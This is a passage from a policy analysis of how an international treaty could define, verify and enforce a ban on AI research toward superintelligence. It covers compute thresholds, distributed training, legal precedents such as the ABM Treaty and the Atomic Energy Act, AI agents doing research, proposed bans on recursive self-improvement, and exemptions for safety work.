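A limit low enough to prevent this would affect many people. A single H100 could do the work in about 11 hours. If an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, as MIRI estimates, those computers could do it in one and a half to five days. A ban on experiments of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would also stop a university group from training a language model of 600 million parameters by the usual recipe. To enforce the ban, governments would have to monitor home computers, which MIRI wants a research ban to avoid.

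### What a small experiment cannot show

The 42 minutes would be enough to invent the Transformer, but not to learn how valuable it would become. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage grew with the size of the training run. Scher adds that researchers who test ideas at scale need more compute, which makes them easier to detect.

Barnett's list also suggests that some discoveries need large experiments. Seven of the 36 innovations took more than 10²³ FLOP, and all seven date from 2022 or later. One is the scaling recipe of Hoffmann and colleagues, which came from research meant to find out what happens as models grow.

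A compute limit may therefore hinder researchers more in choosing between ideas than in coming up with them. According to Scher, studies of automated AI research reach different conclusions about how much a shortage of compute would slow it. Under a limit, researchers could also still publish everything they found in small experiments, and a secret project with a large cluster could then test the most promising ideas. This is a strong argument for combining compute limits with some direct restriction on research, as Barnett recommends.

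### How a fixed threshold ages

MIRI's thresholds for monitoring and prohibition are a factor of 100 apart. Once better methods have saved that much compute, anyone with 16 H100s could train a model that now takes a prohibited run in about a week, without asking. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time until then is:

years = log(100) ÷ log(r)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a factor of 100 is used up |
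|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 16 times | 20 months |
| 20 times | 18 months |
| 60 times | 13 months |

The threefold rate comes from the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates, all close to threefold or fourfold a year.

The faster rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which analyzes models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it measures how quickly the least training compute any model had used to reach that score fell. The median decline was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The analyst forecast a 20-fold decline for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

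In the discussion of the full analysis, a reader argued that the method was unreliable because its detailed results ranged from about 1.2 to more than 19,000 times a year. The reader also blamed two unusually inefficient models for the high average. The analyst removed both and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44, and the reader withdrew that point. The two agreed that three times a year was too low for this kind of progress and that a fall of about 13 times over the next year was plausible.

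The older rate covers only pre-training, while the newer one also includes post-training and the benefit of copying, which means training smaller models on a strong model's output. Under a treaty, people could still copy the best models that existed before it, but there would be no better ones to copy. The rate of 60 is therefore probably a better guide to how quickly small developers could match today's best models than to how quickly anyone could surpass them.

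Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that progress is very fast but notes that changing the statistical assumptions can move some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests most of the gain may come from better data. If so, a research ban that covered algorithms but not data would do little to keep the thresholds from becoming outdated.

On some measures, a hundredfold saving is also a smaller gain than it sounds. Using a simplified model, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that halving an AI model's error rate on a fixed test takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. At the threefold rate, a developer at the same compute limit would halve the errors in about four years. That may be harmless for many tasks, but it matters if a small drop in errors is enough to make an AI system dangerous.

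Hardware growth creates a similar problem for a pause, even if nobody improves an algorithm. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between two rival powers whose stock of compute doubles every six months. In its illustrative numbers, the weaker power would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of the pause, but less than six months after two years, which would leave the other side less time to respond. MIRI's plan to track every new AI chip is meant to make such a secret effort harder.

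The parties can respond to better algorithms by lowering the thresholds. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can do so immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless it is approved by the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the monitoring threshold would have to fall to 10²⁰ FLOP after 4.2 years. Sixteen H100s can perform that many operations in less than two hours, yet the Transformer's inventors used less than half as many. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable if a single consumer chip can ever train a catastrophically dangerous model.

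### Splitting the work

A developer can stay under a compute limit on each run by doing many small experiments. The MIRI draft partly covers this, since its definition of a training run includes large searches in which a developer trains many versions of a model with different settings. An inspector could count the whole search as one run. It is less clear how the inspector should count 50 experiments on different ideas for the same project. A monthly compute budget for each organisation would avoid this question, but the developer could then divide the project among several organisations.

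A developer can split a large training run across several sites, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares to laundering money through many deposits, each too small for the bank to report. Developers normally train large models in one place because the chips have to exchange data quickly, but newer methods need much less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryć, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, which links several clusters, from decentralised training, which relies on contributions from a community. A regulator might inspect the few owners of the clusters, but would find it harder to deal with many volunteers.

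MIRI's draft always treated chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so dividing a large run among undeclared sites was already illegal. This was hard to enforce because the owner of any one small site could deny being part of a larger cluster. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains a change to the definition, which now also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that evasion would then cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also recommends tracking chips, examining financial records and encouraging whistleblowers.

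More sites mean more people who might report the project, so these measures should help against a very large secret run. They do little about research, because many of the experiments in Barnett's list would fit on a cluster that nobody has to declare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also cites a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing and that controlling it would mean controlling all computer networks. This is too pessimistic about the largest runs today, but according to the paper, they could become hard to detect within a decade.

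### Moving the work out of pre-training

A small experiment can have a large effect if it starts from a powerful model. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists several ways to get frontier capabilities without a large training run, including training an existing model further, reusing its parts, and using more compute when the model answers. MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP directly covers only further training, and developers need no approval for further training that uses less than 10²² FLOP. A group with 16 H100s could therefore spend a week improving a downloaded model that took thousands of times as much compute to train, and the compute thresholds would not stop it.

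None of the existing legal thresholds in *Beyond Training* applies to inference. The philosopher Toby Ord warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a rapid increase in inference compute could derail governance based on training thresholds, since a developer could train a smaller model and run it for longer on each query.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines how far inference compute can substitute for training compute. To score 70% on a test of graduate-level science, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens of inference, while those trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million. The paper estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference, although these two token counts differ by a factor of only about 14. On either figure,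 the developer needs considerably more compute each time the model is used. Scores also stop rising after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training do better at every amount of inference, so training thresholds still limit what a developer can achieve.

Inference could weaken the thresholds more when developers use it to produce training data. A developer can let a model work on problems for a long time, keep the best answers and train a new model of the same size on them. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that companies repeat this cycle to build ever better models. But the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 per year, so producing such data is becoming much cheaper.

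### Choosing what to count

The total for a project also depends on how developers count operations. The MIRI draft requires them to count operations either in the format they used or as the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Without this rule, switching to 8-bit arithmetic could make the same training run appear half as large.

The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, which appears to leave out the compute used to generate training data with an existing model. A developer could use 10²³ FLOP to generate excellent data and 9 × 10²¹ FLOP to train on it, and the run would stay below the draft's reporting threshold. MIRI acknowledges that the rules for counting FLOP need more work.

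The treaty could count all the computation a project runs, including data generation and failed attempts. Inspectors could then compare the total with the chips' records without deciding what each calculation was for. This would work in a monitored facility, but inspectors would have no such records for 16 undeclared H100s.

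## Choosing which acts are banned

A treaty that defines a category of research must also state which acts it bans. It could ban conducting the research, publishing it, funding it or using its results. Inspectors can detect some of these acts much more easily than others, and some are part of ordinary academic life.

Suppose a researcher thinks of an optimiser that would cut training compute tenfold, and everyone agrees that the treaty bans research on it. Several acts must follow before the idea improves a product, and the law could intervene at any of them.

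### From an idea to a product

A ban could apply as early as the moment a researcher has an idea, but nobody can observe a thought, and the researcher may not have meant to have it. Governments could only watch or question the people most likely to have such ideas. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Scher suggests interviews and lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. Article IX of the treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It* suggests monitoring the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who used to do restricted research. The November draft leaves out whereabouts. Both versions handle accidental ideas more sensibly, by requiring each country to set up a secure way to report and contain them.

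Research is hard to do without notes, so it often leaves written records that a search can find. These records are useful as evidence, but banning private notes would be a poor choice because violators would keep fewer of them, and honest researchers might stop keeping the records that could clear them.

Code shows exactly what a method does, and an AI reviewer could read all the code in a laboratory that has declared itself to inspectors. But a new optimiser may take only a few dozen lines, which a researcher could write at home. A ban on coding would also affect students who write such programs as exercises, and it would apply before anyone knows whether the programs work.

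Researchers often learn whether an idea is any good by running a small test. Banning small tests would prevent many discoveries if inspectors could detect them, but many tests use too few chips for anyone to find. Software on declared chips could look for suspicious patterns in power draw, memory use and user identity. It would still struggle to tell a test of a new optimiser from a student's project, because the two might differ by only a few dozen lines of code.

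Testing a method at scale requires a large cluster, so far fewer people do it and inspectors have much more to observe. A ban on these tests would affect almost no students and few universities. By then, however, the researcher has a method that works on small models and may have told others about it.

Publication is easy to detect, because authors want people to read their work. The IAEA already collects and analyses open scientific literature to check on nuclear programmes, and Scher thinks this would also work well for AI. Preventing publication can matter even after a discovery. Mark and Scher recount how physicists who feared a German atomic bomb began withholding papers in 1940. One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite incorrectly and rejected it in favour of heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient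 quantity. But secrecy prevents other scientists from checking a result, and it does not stop the discoverer from using it.

Teaching spreads the skills as well as the discovery. Inspectors could check course catalogues but not conversations between professors and students. A ban on teaching would seriously disrupt universities because, as Mark and Scher point out, many of the algorithms that developers use are similar or identical to those in graduate courses. Banning lessons on how to design optimisers would remove part of the curriculum, although a ban that covered only the new optimiser would be narrow.

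The last act is using the method in a product. A ban on use applies even when the research took place in secret or in another country, and it leaves scientists free to study and publish. Inspectors could test new models for unexplained gains in capability, although Scher regards such a gain only as a reason to investigate. But if only use were banned, the discovery would remain available to any country that left the treaty.

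### The acts in MIRI's draft

Besides forbidding countries to conduct or allow banned research, Article VIII of the November draft forbids them, in paragraph 4, to "assist, encourage, or share" it. The paragraph gives these examples:

- funding or procuring it
- hosting or supervising it
- teaching or publishing it
- providing controlled tools or chips
- facilitating collaboration

The book's *Article VIII* has the same list. The list adds little when a whole project is in one country, because that country's government can stop the researchers. It matters more when the work crosses borders. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second country to operate chips in a third. If the treaty banned only conducting research, the first government could argue that only the payroll was in its country, the second that no experiment ran on its territory,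 and the third that it had only a data centre. With the longer list, the first country is responsible for the funding, the second for the employee's work and the third for hosting the chips.

Funding and hosting are also easier to investigate than thinking or coding, since they leave records such as bank transfers, contracts and electricity bills. Governments could look for unusual chip rentals and hiring, or run sting operations in which an agent poses as a customer and asks a chip owner to host an illegal project.

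However, the paragraph binds the "Parties", meaning governments, and their duty to stop private organisations covers only the banned research itself. A government could therefore claim it has no obligation to stop a private investor from funding a project abroad. The drafters evidently intended otherwise, because their notes describe the paragraph as making each state responsible for preventing the individual activities. Adding one sentence to the treaty would close this gap.

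The list also omits use. A company that trains a product with a leaked method may not be doing research. The approved-methods list would prevent this in a monitored run, but nothing in Article VIII clearly prevents it in a run below 10²² FLOP.

Some of the other verbs are too broad. A conference organiser facilitates collaboration, and a cloud company may host thousands of projects without knowing what they are. The article can apply to either even if they don't know that the research is banned. I think private parties should be liable for assistance only if they know this, and large chip owners should have a separate duty to check what their customers are doing.

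### The ABM Treaty and field testing

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice when they negotiated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. The treaty allowed each country two defence sites, later reduced to one. Article V also prohibited them from developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The treaty did not mention research or define "develop".

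Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1972 that the ban on development, which the treaty did not define, began when a prototype or rough working model moved from the laboratory to field testing. Scientists could still study, design and test such systems in the laboratory. Smith said verification was an important reason for drawing the line there. Neither country could see inside the other's laboratories, but satellites and other remote sensors could observe field tests.

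In AI, the nearest equivalent of a field test is a large training run. A treaty could allow ideas, notes, code and small experiments, and ban only tests above a certain amount of compute. This would avoid most of the harm to universities. But researchers can send a training method to anyone as a file, whereas a country cannot use a missile defence until it builds the physical system. The ABM approach would work well against methods whose value appears only in large runs, but badly against those that small tests show to be useful.

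Disagreement over what the rule covered later weakened it. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to build defences in space, announced that it now read the treaty as banning only the deployment of systems based on new technologies, such as lasers, and not their development or testing. It said its programme would keep to the older reading for the time being. At the Reykjavik summit the next year, Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to confine the American programme to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and they failed to agree on large cuts in nuclear weapons. Senator Sam Nunn examined the records of the treaty's negotiation and ratification and rejected the new interpretation in 1987. The Clinton administration returned to the older one in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

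Much of this argument was possible because the explanation of "develop" was in Senate testimony, not in the treaty, and because the treaty was unclear about technologies that did not yet exist. An AI treaty that starts its ban at testing should define "test" in its text and state that the definition covers methods not yet invented.

### Information that is secret from the start

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 takes nearly the opposite approach. It restricts "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing nuclear material and using it for power. Officials can exempt information that is safe to publish. Any of this data they have not exempted is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private scientist creates it by accident. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

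Under such a rule, the tenfold optimiser would be secret as soon as the researcher thought of it. Unlike a system in which officials classify discoveries one at a time, this would make it unlawful for the researcher to post the idea online while waiting for a decision. But the researcher would have to recognise that the idea qualified, which is easier with a design for a hydrogen bomb than with a change to an optimiser.

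Few scientists outside governments and their contractors need to design nuclear weapons, but machine-learning researchers work mainly in universities and companies. Scher notes that some develop their code in public repositories. These practices would have to change, at least for work close to the banned category.

In practice, the government would still have to catch people at a later stage, because the act's penalties apply to unauthorised disclosure. Prosecutors seldom use those penalties. According to Mark and Scher, Ben-Ami Kadish, arrested by the United States in 2008 for passing about 150 documents to an Israeli contact, was charged with espionage even though some of the documents contained restricted nuclear data. Officials often avoid trials for leaks because presenting the evidence could reveal more secrets.

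The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid patent applicants from disclosing, publishing or using their inventions. Scher and colleagues note that officials have issued hundreds of these secrecy orders for cryptography. Inventors who never apply for a patent avoid this check, and researchers who improve AI training often publish their methods or keep them secret instead.

### What the US Constitution allows

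A treaty cannot override the Constitution in American law, so any ban would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write, discuss and teach them, but probably not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. It does not cover computer hardware.

A scheme for classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The closest precedent for overcoming that presumption is a 1979 case in which a district court blocked *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. Mark and Scher also point out that the government had direct evidence of what a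 hydrogen bomb can do, while the extinction risk from AI remains a prediction.

Licensing is easier to defend. A rule that people need permission before they train or release a model may also restrain speech, but courts accept such systems if they have four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing an application
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a requirement that the government justify any refusal

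MIRI's wording would make the first safeguard hard to meet. A licensing office that refused a project because it would "materially advance toward ASI" would have trouble showing that it had applied a clear standard. A limit on training compute would be much easier to defend.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld a ban that prevented an American group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organisations. The government did not have to prove that either organisation planned an imminent attack on the United States. This precedent might support a ban on training staff for a known illegal AI project, but it gives much less support to a ban on ordinary university courses, because the case concerned help for particular organisations.

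Congress would probably have to pass a new law in any case. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would probably need new legislation, although existing laws such as the Defense Production Act might achieve part of it. The constitutional analysis in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) is also less settled than its detail suggests. MIRI's page for the work presents it as a starting point on a subject outside the supervising team's expertise.

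Research by AI systems may have less constitutional protection than research by people. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that the output of a system like ChatGPT is nobody's protected speech, because the system has no constitutional rights, its developer did not choose the message, and its answer is not the user's speech, just as another person's answer would not be. Mark and Scher disagree in part. They expect courts to protect text that people use AI to produce, because the user means to communicate something and others have a right to hear it. The disagreement matters less for an AI agent that tests optimisers without communicating with anyone. On either view, a person who later publishes the agent's results would have a stronger claim to protection.

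### Which acts inspectors could reach

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking a research ban and groups them by target, such as secret projects or declared chips. The table sorts the main ones by the act each could detect.

| Act | In a declared laboratory | In a secret project |
|---|---|---|
| Having the idea | Interviews | Interviews, if inspectors know whom to ask |
| Writing it down | Required records, monitored work computers | Search warrants |
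| Coding it | AI review of all code | Search warrants |
| Testing it small | Monitoring of declared chips | Whistleblowers |
| Testing it at scale | Review of training code | Whistleblowers, intelligence on data centres |
| Publishing it | Review before publication | Monitoring of public research |
| Teaching it | Embedded auditors | Whistleblowers |
| Funding or hosting it | Records, auditors | Financial intelligence, sting operations |
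| Using it in a product | Review of training code, tests for unexplained gains | Tests after release |

Seventeen of the 28 mechanisms apply only to declared organisations or declared chips. In a cooperating laboratory, inspectors could follow almost every act after the idea. In a secret project, they would depend mostly on informants and luck until the work needed a large cluster. What inspectors can prove therefore depends more on where the research happens than on which act the treaty bans.

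Whistleblowers can reveal any act that more than one person knows about. Scher suggests using the American financial regulator's programme as a model. It gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar programme would help expose violations by a company or government project with many staff, but not by a researcher working alone at home. The best hope of detecting lone researchers may be that those who break the ban for ideological reasons like to publish their work.

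Inspectors would also need access to undeclared sites. Under the November draft, a country can face up to 20 inspections of suspected sites a year and must open each site within 24 hours. A country could not remove a large data centre in that time without anyone noticing, but it could easily delete the code for an optimiser. Each inspection also needs a consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no country has ever requested one.

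### When an AI system does the research

The November draft requires each country to prevent banned research "by any entity within its jurisdiction", but does not define "entity". If the word means a person or an organisation, it is unclear who has broken the rule when an AI model works out a better training method.

A researcher who tells a model to invent a more efficient optimiser is clearly doing research, with the model as a tool. Cases where nobody asked for research are harder. A company might ask an agent to fix a slow training program, and the agent might invent a new optimiser. A user might ask a chatbot why a small model is learning slowly and receive a useful new idea in reply. Neither the company nor the user meant to do banned research, and the user may not even realise that the reply contains a research result.

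A workable clause could prohibit people from directing an AI system to do banned research and require the system's operator to take reasonable steps to prevent such research. An operator who discovered an accidental result would have to report it through the same channel as a human researcher. This would keep the legal duties on people and organisations, so the treaty would not have to settle whether a model can "conduct" research.

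Such cases are now common enough to matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. OpenAI still describes humans as central to its research. These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they do not mean that AI does half of the company's research. They show that one project can now mix human and AI work at nearly every stage.

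When AI models do the research, what inspectors can observe also changes. They can't see a person's first idea, but a model often writes out its reasoning, which software on monitored chips could read. Scher proposes running automated classifiers on users' requests, the model's answers and its tool use. This could catch banned research before anyone has written code. It would also mean scanning everybody's conversations with AI, and a user or a model could disguise the subject. Inference needs relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor almost every relevant cluster to be confident of catching banned research.

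The alternative is to keep capable models from doing the research. A treaty might allow monitored chips to run only approved models, or require developers to train new models on data with at most 5% computer code and show that these models score poorly on tests of AI research. But a low score would not prove that a model lacks the ability, and a limit on code would make models worse at ordinary programming, which is one of their most popular uses.

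Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to substantially advance superintelligence through inference alone, which made monitoring easier. They warned that this would change if development continued. OpenAI's figures suggest that it is changing, and a treaty signed now would have to control what existing models do as well as the training of new ones.

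### Bans on recursive self-improvement

Several recent proposals would restrict only automated AI research. Their supporters usually call the danger recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that people use the term inconsistently. The widest definition requires only that a technology contribute to its own improvement, which almost every technology does. A narrower definition requires AI to have fully automated the process of improving AI.

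Neither definition would work well in a ban. The wide one would cover a programmer who uses AI to fix a typo in training code. A company could avoid the narrow one by having a human approve each experiment.

Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask whether progress has become self-sustaining, so that it would speed up even with no more researchers or chips. In their basic model, this happens when:

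effect of past discoveries on new ones + (effect of AI capability on discoveries × effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. The first term is usually below 1, because new ideas become harder to find. The second describes the loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They calculate that the sum passes 1 if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general AI capability, raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by roughly 9% since coding agents appeared, and the figure seems to be rising.

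This describes the danger much better than "AI that improves AI" does, but it would make a poor legal test. An inspector would need to know how fast each company's algorithms are improving and how much its models contribute to that improvement, and companies do not publish either figure. By the time anyone had measured them, the acceleration might already have begun.

The proposals in Congress use simpler terms. Casar and Sanders have a bill that would ban developing or deploying superintelligence. Reason reported in November 2026 that Casar has called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. He uses the term to mean AI that builds better AI. According to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna is planning another bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties. Common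 Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes Khanna's bill as a temporary ban on "recursive AI".

A ban on "self-improving AI" could fail if courts read it literally. A company's model usually helps design its successor rather than altering itself, so the company could argue that no system had improved itself. Casar's version avoids this problem, but it needs to define how much help counts as building. The clause would be clearer if it listed the acts that people may not delegate to an AI system, such as choosing which training methods to test or running the experiments without human approval.

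Other proposals would slow automated research without banning it. The think tank IFP cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" such research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States and China jointly develop guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance.

LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* defines recursive self-improvement as using AI to automate AI development. It discusses a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a US-China deal with a "speed limit" on the practice. A speed limit would let some automated research continue, but the parties would have to agree on what to measure. They could limit the compute that agents use for research, which inspectors can measure on monitored chips. They could instead limit the rate of algorithmic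 progress, but this would have all the difficulties of an outcome test.

The article is mainly about why China would accept such a deal. American export controls limit China's supply of chips, so better algorithms are its main chance of catching up. If China limited AI-assisted research on algorithms while the export controls continued, it would give up that chance. LawAI therefore proposes that the United States offer China equal access to chips in return for a ban on recursive self-improvement. MIRI's draft would already allow much of this trade, since it includes a presumption of approval for chip sales between members as long as inspectors can track the chips.

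## Writing the exemptions and deciding hard cases

Any definition of the banned research will cover some work that the parties want to continue, so the treaty needs exemptions. Violators can exploit each exemption by relabelling their projects. If medical research is exempt, a laboratory with a better way of training general-purpose models can try it on medical scans first and call the project medical. Drafters have to word the exemptions so that relabelling a project is not enough to qualify, and decide who will rule on the cases that the wording leaves open.

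### Research on one application

The book version of *Article VIII* has no exemption for applications, while the November version has two. Its first paragraph leaves research on specific applications unrestricted if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities "toward ASI levels". The second permits and encourages such research if it does not advance general capabilities at all. A robotics project that makes models slightly more capable in general meets only the first condition, so it would be lawful but not "permitted and encouraged". The difference is probably a drafting slip, but a lawyer could use it to argue for or against restricting such a project.

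The examples are a bigger problem because Scher and colleagues list "scientific discovery" and "industrial automation" as specific applications. A company building an AI scientist for every field could say it has just one application. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen warns in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* that such a developer could claim to be making a tool that is good at thinking and bad at acting. The ban would therefore have to cover general-purpose scientific tools by name.

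Benson-Tilsen was also the reader who asked MIRI's drafters, in the online discussion of their report, what category of research could work. He offered six candidate tests and called them bad ideas meant to provoke better ones. The protein model ESM3 shows how these tests would work. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) describes how ESM3 represents a protein's sequence, shape and function as tokens and learns to fill in missing ones. The model uses a Transformer, as chatbots do. Its largest version has 98 billion parameters and took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, slightly more than MIRI's limit.

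| Candidate test | Result for ESM3 | An easy way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The developer declares one specific task, much narrower than predicting text | Passes, if everything about proteins counts as one task | Give a broad task a narrow name |
| The project does not search a space rich in possible algorithms, or speed up such a search | Unclear, since training any large network could count as such a search | Describe the search as adjusting settings |
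| The system fails when researchers remove its specialist knowledge | Passes only if training data counts as knowledge | Add a specialist part that is easy to replace later |
| The system works badly when others copy it to another field | Fails, because Transformers work in many fields | Tie the code to one data format |
| Testers cannot make the system do certain listed things | Passes, if the list concerns planning or programming | Demonstrate a powerful method on a weak model |
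| The stated reasons for the research are specific to its field | Passes | Have a biologist write the application |

The test that removes specialist knowledge works better for some systems than others. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's 2021 model for predicting protein shapes, compares each protein with related ones from other species, and is much less accurate when there are few to compare. ESM3 doesn't need that comparison because it gets its information about proteins from its training data. If the regulator counts training data as specialist knowledge, ESM3 passes the test, but so does a chatbot, which would be useless without its training text.

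The copying test is the most useful of the six, although ESM3 fails Benson-Tilsen's wording of it. The Transformer inside ESM3 would work on English text, but the Transformer is already widely available. The new part of ESM3 is a way to turn protein shapes into tokens, which does nothing for English. A treaty could apply the test only to new components. Inspectors would put the new component into a small language model and see whether it helped. Like any small experiment, this would miss methods that help only in large models.

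This version of the test also blocks the easiest kind of relabelling. Every neural network needs an optimiser, so a laboratory could develop one for chatbots and call the work protein research. The laboratory would gain nothing from that label if the exemption covered the protein model but not a general-purpose optimiser invented along the way. The drawback is that some biologists do improve general methods and would need a ruling before publishing. Inspectors would also have to look at the data. A protein team has a good reason to add scientific articles, so that users can ask questions in English, but with enough articles the model becomes a general one. A limit on the share of ordinary text would be simple to check.

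ESM3 would also need permission for its size. Article IV of the November draft lets the technical body allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. But the article also limits runs above the monitoring threshold to techniques on the approved list, and it does not clearly waive this limit for exempt projects. The team could get permission for the run and still have to wait for approval of its protein tokens, so one application should cover both.

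### Safety research

Article VIII has no exemption for safety research. Article IV mentions safety evaluations as a reason to allow a larger training run, but testing finished models is only part of safety research. Researchers also look for training methods that make models behave better, and some of those methods have made models much more useful.

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. Christiano and colleagues developed the modern form in 2017, partly to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down precisely. OpenAI then applied it to GPT-3 and later used it in ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They also found that the training slightly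 lowered scores on several standard language tests, so a regulator who relied on such tests would have concluded that this safety method made models slightly worse.

Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a trained network, can lead to better architectures. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a Transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy what came after it. Later that year Fu, Dao and colleagues used a task based on this finding to work out why state-space models were worse than Transformers at language. They designed a new layer, H3, to fix the weakness, and a small model that combined H3 with two attention layers predicted text slightly better than a Transformer of the same size. A rule about the Anthropic team's purpose would not have prevented this, because they were only explaining an existing network.

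Anthropic now has a rule that depends on this distinction. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the waiting period as experimental.

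The words "aimed at" make this a purpose test. Anthropic's staff can use the new model for safety research on the first day. Suppose an engineer asks it to speed up the program that checks answers for dangerous content, and the same change makes training faster. The aim was safety, so the work complies with the wording. The sentence also leaves open who decides what a project is aimed at.

Amodei accepts that a line is hard to draw, because companies have used AI for years on routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, while a future model might build its successor without human help. He proposes that the law require a wait longer than Anthropic's 14 days, initially 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model can help improve future ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 14-day wait, if applied throughout a period of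 rapid AI-driven progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Häggström dismisses the 14-day rule as far too weak, calculating that it would gain 84 days over six generations of models. Mislabelling some research hardly matters when the delay is this short, but it would matter a lot in a treaty meant to hold for decades.

A rule can instead name the one permitted use. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company use a new version of a model only for safety testing until a set number of days after it files the version's digital fingerprint with an auditor. A dishonest engineer would then have to pass off other work as safety testing, which is harder than denying that it was capabilities research. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version to deal with a specific incident, and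 a standards body or the legislature would later confirm or revoke the decision.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err on the side of restriction, counting a harmless activity as capabilities work rather than missing a harmful one. They want to limit the compute that companies use to improve AI. They note that the definition hardest to evade would count everything an AI company does. They exclude narrow safety work and narrow product development, but suggest dropping those exclusions if they prove hard to judge. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This is reasonable for a limit on a company's compute, but a research ban can't do the same, because many of the innovations in Barnett's study needed little compute.

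Accounting has a similar limit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computation and report how much goes to capabilities research. It argues that a basic version would be too easy to game, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. For a company with 100,000 H100s, 6% of its compute is 6,000 chips, 375 times the largest cluster that MIRI would leave undeclared.

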